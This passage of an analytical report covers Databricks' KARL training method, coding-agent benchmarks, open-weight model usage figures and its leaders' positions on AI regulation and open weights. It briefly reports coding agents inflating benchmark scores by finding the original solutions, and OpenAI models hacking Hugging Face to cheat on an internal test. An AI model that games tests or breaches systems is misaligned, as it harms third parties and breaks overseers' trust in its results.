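2. The model attempted each question eight times. The team discarded questions that it always or never got right, then used small OpenAI models to weed out ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.
3. The team trained the model on the remaining attempts, rewarding the good ones.
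4. The improved model wrote a new set of questions, and the team repeated the process.

The two rounds used about 20,000 questions. In the third step, each attempt y earns a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then tries to satisfy this equation for every attempt:

β × ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) = r(y) − V

V = β × ln(average of e^(r/β) over the eight attempts)

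Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives the attempt before and after training. V reflects how well the model already does on the question, and β controls how much the model can change in one round. In practice the team set β separately in the two formulas. Suppose β is 1 and two of the eight attempts succeeded. V is then about 0.36, so the target is to make each successful attempt 1.9 times as likely and each failed one 0.7 times as likely. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, r would equal V and the model would learn nothing, so the team discarded such questions.

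The team could generate a large batch of attempts in advance and reuse it. More common methods need fresh attempts from the latest version of the model throughout training, which costs more.

Databricks tested KARL on six sets of search tasks, two of which resembled its training questions.

| Model | Two familiar tests | Four unfamiliar tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 55.4 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
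| KARL, one attempt | 69.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 |
| KARL, ten attempts | 77.1 | 62.7 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 67.5 |

With ten attempts, KARL generates ten answers to the question in parallel, then uses them to write a final one. It matched Anthropic's best model at the time, with about 33% lower cost per question and a 47% shorter wait.

The training added 14 points on the familiar tests but only 2.5 on the others, so it taught less general skill than the overall scores suggest. Most of the remaining improvement came from repeated attempts, which also help a model without this training. With twenty attempts each, GLM 4.5 Air was only 1.9 to 5.9 points behind KARL on every test. The cost result is stronger, because KARL learned to search more efficiently and scored higher than the model it started from while costing less per question. That saving may matter more than a few benchmark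 points to a company that sells AI by the query.

### Ghodsi's argument that models are interchangeable

Ghodsi argues that language models are becoming interchangeable. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and customers can switch between them fairly easily, so no developer can charge much more than its rivals for long. In his view, lasting value lies in what competitors cannot copy. A bank, for example, has its own records, and it needs systems to find the right record, control who sees it and check the model's answer. Databricks sells such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

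Ghodsi also says businesses use models in tiers. They send routine work to cheap open-weight models and call Claude or GPT only when they have to, according to PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic*, a summary of CNBC's reporting from May 2026. Many of the cheap models are Chinese, and Ghodsi called one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a game changer. Databricks runs most of the models in its catalogue on its own service, but customers are responsible for complying with each developer's terms.

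In July 2026 Databricks raised money at a valuation of $188 billion, three times its $62 billion valuation when it signed with Anthropic. It planned to spend part of the money on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to serve open-weight models. The margins are presumably attractive, because Databricks has to share revenue with Anthropic when customers use Claude, but its main cost for many open-weight models is the chips.

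Decent evidence suggests that open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a general index in September, at 60% of the price. But closed models held the top four places, and Mozilla found that the gap of about four months reopens with each round of releases. During those months, customers with problems that only the newest closed model can solve have no open substitute. Ghodsi's argument therefore holds better for routine work than for hard problems, which fits his account of how businesses divide their spending.

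### What Databricks' coding tests found

Databricks tested the argument on its own programmers' work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, published by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues on 8 July 2026, used recent code changes that Databricks engineers had written by hand. The team described the goal of each change to an AI agent, let it write its own version, and then checked that version with tests the agent had not seen. Some early scores looked too high because the agents could find the engineers' original solutions in the project's history, so the team cut off access to it.

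Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on quality and cost about a third less per task ($1.28 compared with $1.94). Price per token was a poor guide to cost per task. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 was about 1.7 times cheaper per token than Opus 4.8 but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task ($2.09). It also completed fewer of the tasks, 81% compared with 87%.

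The choice of harness, the program that runs the model and selects which code to give it, could change the cost by more than a factor of two without affecting quality. This supports Ghodsi's claim about the systems around the model better than the scores do.

The team also found that about a quarter of its engineers' requests were simple and 60% were of medium difficulty, yet engineers used the most expensive models by default. In August, Databricks introduced a feature that picks a model for each coding task.

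By November two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, passed 93.1% of the coding tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each passed 89.1%. The Claude model cost $1.62 per task and the GPT model $0.05, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Customers who choose by these results would have little reason to pay 32 times as much for the same pass rate, unless they also have problems harder than those in the benchmark. In Ghodsi's tiers, closed models are expensive and open ones are cheap, but the $0.05 GPT model is closed, so closed developers can compete for routine work too. After the July test, Gaba and colleagues decided to send more routine work to small closed models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini.

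The benchmark's tasks come from private code, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But it covers only one company's code, and that company earns money from serving the open-weight models that did well.

### How much customers use open-weight models

Databricks published its AI Index on 16 November 2026. The data come from Unity Gateway, software that customers use to send requests to AI models and monitor the costs. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November.

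The increase was large, but it had stopped before the index came out. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by the investor Tomasz Tunguz in which the share reached about 33% in September and then settled near 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. This is what one would expect if customers were choosing on cost and had no particular attachment to open weights, though the timing doesn't prove that the price cuts caused the plateau.

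The 30.9% figure covers only models that Databricks hosts. It excludes traffic that customers send through the gateway to models hosted by other companies. Much of that traffic probably goes to closed developers, so the open-weight share of all gateway traffic is probably lower. The figure also does not mean that 30.9% of companies use open-weight models, since a few heavy users could produce most of the tokens.

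Other platforms report very different shares. Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than 60% of traffic in May on OpenRouter, a service popular with independent developers. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on the gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Each platform attracts different kinds of customers, so none of these figures represents the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, called all existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and said he had not seen a published breakdown from the largest cloud companies.

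A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received under 4% of the money, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The average closed-model token therefore cost roughly ten times as much:

(96% / 71%) ÷ (4% / 29%) ≈ 9.8

If the same price gap applied at Databricks, 30.9% of tokens would account for only about 4% of spending, though the true gap there may be smaller or larger. Databricks publishes charts of "wallet share", but it calculates them from developers' list prices, so they miss any discounts. Token counts also overstate the use of wordy models, because a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job generates twice the traffic.

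Databricks also reported that customers were spreading their work across more model providers. In July, 64% of companies on the gateway had used only one provider, and the share had fallen to 28% by 2 November. This overstates the change, because Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, even once. The July figure covers at most 12 days and the November figure covers 15 weeks, so the share would have fallen even if habits had stayed the same.

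### Whether Databricks gave up open development

MPT-7B and DBRX both demonstrated the training platform, so open models were a way to sell infrastructure from the beginning. Someone who valued MPT could still reasonably say that Databricks gave up open development, because it bought a team that made open models, withdrew all of them from its service, and now builds on weights from Zhipu and Meta.

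The commercial motive explains more of what happened, including why Databricks so readily began serving Claude, Gemini and GPT. In 2023 it expected customers to pay to train models, and a good model of its own was the best advertisement. By 2026 it was earning money from running models. It needed good open weights for that, but it didn't need to make them because other companies were giving them away.

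Still, other developers lost something when Databricks changed course, because they had been able to study how MosaicML made MPT. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the strict definition of open source requires. Databricks still publishes research methods, and the KARL paper is detailed, but a method for adapting GLM is useful only while someone keeps releasing models like GLM. Databricks now depends on those releases too, and most of the open-weight models in its index come from three Chinese companies.

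## What Databricks and its leaders argue about AI risk and regulation

A law that discouraged the release of open-weight models would hurt Databricks' business. The company signed an open letter on the subject in 2026. Its founders have said much more, but some spoke for themselves or as university professors, and their opinions are not company policy.

### Ghodsi on dangerous AI

Ghodsi explained his views in *AI Food Fights in the Enterprise* (2023), a conversation with Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm a16z was an early investor in Databricks. Horowitz said that many developers of large closed models wanted governments to outlaw open ones. Ghodsi thought a ban would be hard to enforce. He said that the source code of Meta's LLaMA ran to a couple of pages, that its weights had already leaked, and that people could use a model's outputs to train smaller models.

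He said that open models usually lagged behind closed ones, and that a developer that had trained a very large and very good model would typically have little reason to release it. But he expected open models to catch up eventually, as the gains from making models larger diminished. Databricks' behaviour after DBRX fits his point about incentives. Chinese developers keep publishing models close to the best closed ones, which fits his prediction that open models would catch up but not his point about incentives.

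Ghodsi was less dismissive of AI's dangers than his host. He didn't worry much about jobs, since the countries that automated most had become the richest, and he saw deliberate misuse as an old problem that exists even with hammers. But he disagreed with Horowitz's partner Marc Andreessen, who had compared AI to a toaster that will never decide to kill its owner. Ghodsi said a model that can reason could do a lot of damage if someone connected it to robots and let it act freely. He called a highly intelligent system with such control "a big risk", though he did not expect one very soon.

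His main reason was that training a large model in 2023 was slow and extremely expensive. Machines also could not build copies of themselves. "I think that's what is saving us right now," he said. If anyone could train a model as good as the best ones in ten minutes, he argued, somebody would tell an AI to write a million versions of itself and keep the smartest. One version would find a more efficient design that cut the training time to two minutes, and each improvement would speed up the next.

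This is an awkward argument for the owner of MosaicML, a company founded to make training cheaper. Rao's "Mosaic's Law" had the cost of a given capability falling by three-quarters every year. DBRX's final run took about 25 days by the estimate given earlier, or 36,000 minutes. If the trend held for six years, the same cluster could train an equally good model in about nine minutes:

36,000 ÷ 4⁶ ≈ 9

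That alone would not meet Ghodsi's condition, which concerns the best available models, and these keep getting more expensive to train. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that AI can speed up AI development only by training new models very quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent and that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of running its models by 20%. He also describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026 signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. Although training is still expensive, the signatories were worried enough to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

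Ghodsi has taken a calmer line, saying in remarks collected in CEOInterviews.AI's *Ali Ghodsi* that leaders have a responsibility "to not freak people out unnecessarily", for example with talk of existential risk. He also says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived by the definition his Berkeley laboratory used in 2009. In 2023 he expected progress to stall before AGI, so he was presumably using a more demanding definition then.

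Among the dangers of AI, he now stresses cyberattacks. According to the same profile, he told a16z in September 2026 that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks had shrunk from years to hours. Databricks had recently launched a security product, Lake Watch, so it can sell protection against the danger he describes.

Ghodsi has not opposed all regulation. He told Fortune (2023) that AI needed "the right type of regulation". Most people on either side of the 2024 dispute in California could have accepted that phrase.

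### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, aimed at disasters such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. It would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan before training, to be able to shut the model down, and to assess before release whether it could cause such a disaster. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

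The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta that includes Databricks, called for a veto of the bill, saying it would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary ones. The statement does not name individual members, so it is weak evidence of Databricks' own position.

In September 2024, two of Databricks' co-founders, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, signed a separate *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. They signed as Berkeley professors, and none of the 228 signatories listed Databricks as an affiliation. The letter says the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. It supports regulation "grounded in evidence" that makes AI concretely safer, but says SB 1047 does not qualify.

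The letter is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain how the bill would do this harm. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia researcher who also signed it, offered an explanation in a comment. He wrote that open-source developers build on models that large organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish the weights.

The committee had answered the open-source critics in June. It said that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control. The first point is correct, and the margin was large. A newly trained model had to pass two tests, more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million. DBRX used about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations:

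10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 38

Ghodsi said DBRX's whole budget, including mistakes, was about $20 million. He put the final run at $4 million, and at that rate a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $150 million. If computing prices had fallen by a third, such a run would have cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold, and the bill would not have covered it. From 2027, a new state agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold.

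Databricks' other businesses were outside the bill too. A company that fine-tuned a covered model legally became its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times what Databricks used to pretrain DBRX. The bill also required owners of very large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined such a cluster by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the rating used earlier for DBRX, or half that number if the law counted the chips' faster, less precise arithmetic, while DBRX's cluster had 3,072.

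Jain's objection still holds, because Databricks also relied on larger models that Meta had trained. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable precautions against disasters caused by the model or by modified copies of it. The modifications it listed included removing the safeguards, which anyone with the weights can do and no developer of an open-weight model can prevent. The committee's assurance about shutdowns didn't address this.

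No open-weight model had yet reached the threshold. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The dispute was about whether Meta would publish its next model or the one after that. The letter's signatories had a reasonable worry, but it was a prediction about how Meta's lawyers would read a clause, and "stifle open-source AI development" greatly overstated it.

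Lawmakers softened several of the duties in August and passed the bill with both thresholds in place. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because of the threshold that lawmakers had offered to reassure open-source developers. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

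### Open research and competition with China

Andy Konwinski, another co-founder, has argued for openness on the grounds of competition with China rather than safety. In November 2025 TechCrunch reported his warning that the United States was losing its lead in AI research to China. He said that American laboratories had stopped publishing their best ideas while Chinese ones shared theirs, and that doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford now found more of the interesting work in Chinese papers. He pointed out that the transformer came from openly published research. He expects the large American companies to suffer eventually too, because they draw on the same exchange of ideas.

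This argument supports publishing research directly but publishing weights only indirectly, because another scientist can learn more from the data recipe for MPT or the method behind KARL than from a file of parameters. Chinese laboratories can also read American papers, so openness helps the United States keep its lead only if American researchers gain more from the exchange than their rivals do. That may well be true, since the United States has many strong universities and start-ups, but it needs evidence.

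In a December 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), Ghodsi predicted that European and US governments would pay for open models, much as they once paid for national supercomputers, in response to China's dominance of the field. Public money would in effect fund one of Databricks's main supplies, and the digest adds that this kind of pressure on model developers lowers costs for companies like Databricks.

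### The open letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, American policy threatened the supply of open models more directly. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the industry's campaign against a ban. The campaign's main document was Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and a16z.

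Databricks was not one of the 25 but signed soon afterwards. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 organisations, including Databricks, its database business Neon and its rival Snowflake. Signing commits the company to the letter's general position but doesn't show that it helped write the letter.

Much of the letter is about competition. It argues that open weights let a start-up or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers keep expensive models for the problems that need them, which matches Ghodsi's account of how businesses use models in tiers. It also says that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked into a single provider. The letter asks the government to fund computing power and shared datasets for researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It does not mention China, although the ban under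 discussion concerned Chinese models.

On security, the letter concedes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that many outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model, and that relying on only a few closed models would create single points of failure.

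The last claim had some recent evidence behind it. In June 2026, Forlini recounts, the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. A business with products built on either model would have had to replace it at short notice, whereas nobody can take away weights that a company has already downloaded. But this is also the strongest argument for caution, because if the government was right about the danger, it could not have acted had the models been open.

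The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When researchers find a flaw in a program, its maintainers fix it and users install the new version, but an attacker whose model will help with an attack has no reason to update and can keep the old copy. After Databricks withdrew DBRX, for example, copies that people had already downloaded kept working, with the same weak refusals. Outside testers had not needed open weights to find that weakness, since they ran the same tests on closed models such as Claude.

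Openness helps with work that requires access to a model's internals, such as studying how it represents a dangerous request or why a safeguard fails. The letter is right that keeping the weights private does not make a model safe, since closed models also go wrong in ways their developers fail to prevent. That July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal test.

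Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described such a ban as protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China and stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed. He also rejected the letter's security argument. Forlini quotes him as doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

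The two sides were closer than the publicity suggested, since both opposed a ban. They disagreed about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe before publishing it. The letter favors protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would usually mean waiting for evidence of harm. That rule is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but the letter's own admission makes the case for testing before release stronger for weights that no one can recall.

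### The dispute over distillation

Willison was surprised by the letter's defence of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The letter argues that distillation is a normal way to improve and evaluate models and that policymakers should not confuse it with misappropriation. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem, but calls for narrow legal and commercial remedies.

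Amodei called instead for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of running such operations, The Next Web reported. Databricks' AI Index includes model families from all three (DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). If the accusations are true, some of the value Databricks' customers get from these cheap models comes from work OpenAI and Anthropic paid for. Databricks has contracts with both companies.

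The word "distillation" covers acts that differ greatly in law. According to TBPN Digest, Ghodsi said that American start-ups were already distilling Chinese open models into products with American branding, and that the practice was widespread but rarely discussed in public. A start-up may do this if the model's licence allows it, but distilling a closed model against its developer's terms is at least a breach of contract. The letter's best point is that a broad restriction on distillation would catch both. The agencies object to distillation that breaks a developer's terms, and the letter gives no detail on how its narrow remedies would stop a company in another country from doing it.

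Databricks has taken different positions on training models with other models' outputs. MosaicML used ChatGPT's outputs to train MPT-7B-Chat, and the DBRX licence then barred others from using DBRX's outputs in the same way. In 2026 Databricks signed a letter praising distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, a standard by which the DBRX licence was far too strict.

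### Commercial interest and the merits of the argument

Databricks stood to lose from a ban on Chinese models, which it serves to customers and uses in its research. In an interview quoted by CEOInterviews.AI, Ghodsi said customers could either pay $30 million or use a Chinese model for $1 million. Forlini argues that everyone who opposed the ban had a business reason. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Replit builds its product on other companies' models, and OpenAI would rather the government not decide which models may be sold.

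Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheap open-weight models compete with Claude and a crackdown on distillation would protect what it sells. Dismissing arguments because of commercial motives would exclude almost everyone in this debate except some academics. Stoica and Zaharia wrote to Newsom as academics, but they had also co-founded a company that relied on open models.

The letter's argument about competition has much better support than its argument about security. Databricks' customers moved a large share of their tokens to open-weight models within a few months, and OpenAI cut its prices sharply in the same period, which is roughly what the competition argument predicts. On security, the letter cites no studies or figures to show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, and Amodei's reply, as quoted, offers only a judgment of likelihood. Researchers could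 test the claim by comparing how quickly each side finds and uses software flaws with open models of known ability. Until they do, the letter's 270 signatures and Anthropic's refusal to sign are weak evidence either way.
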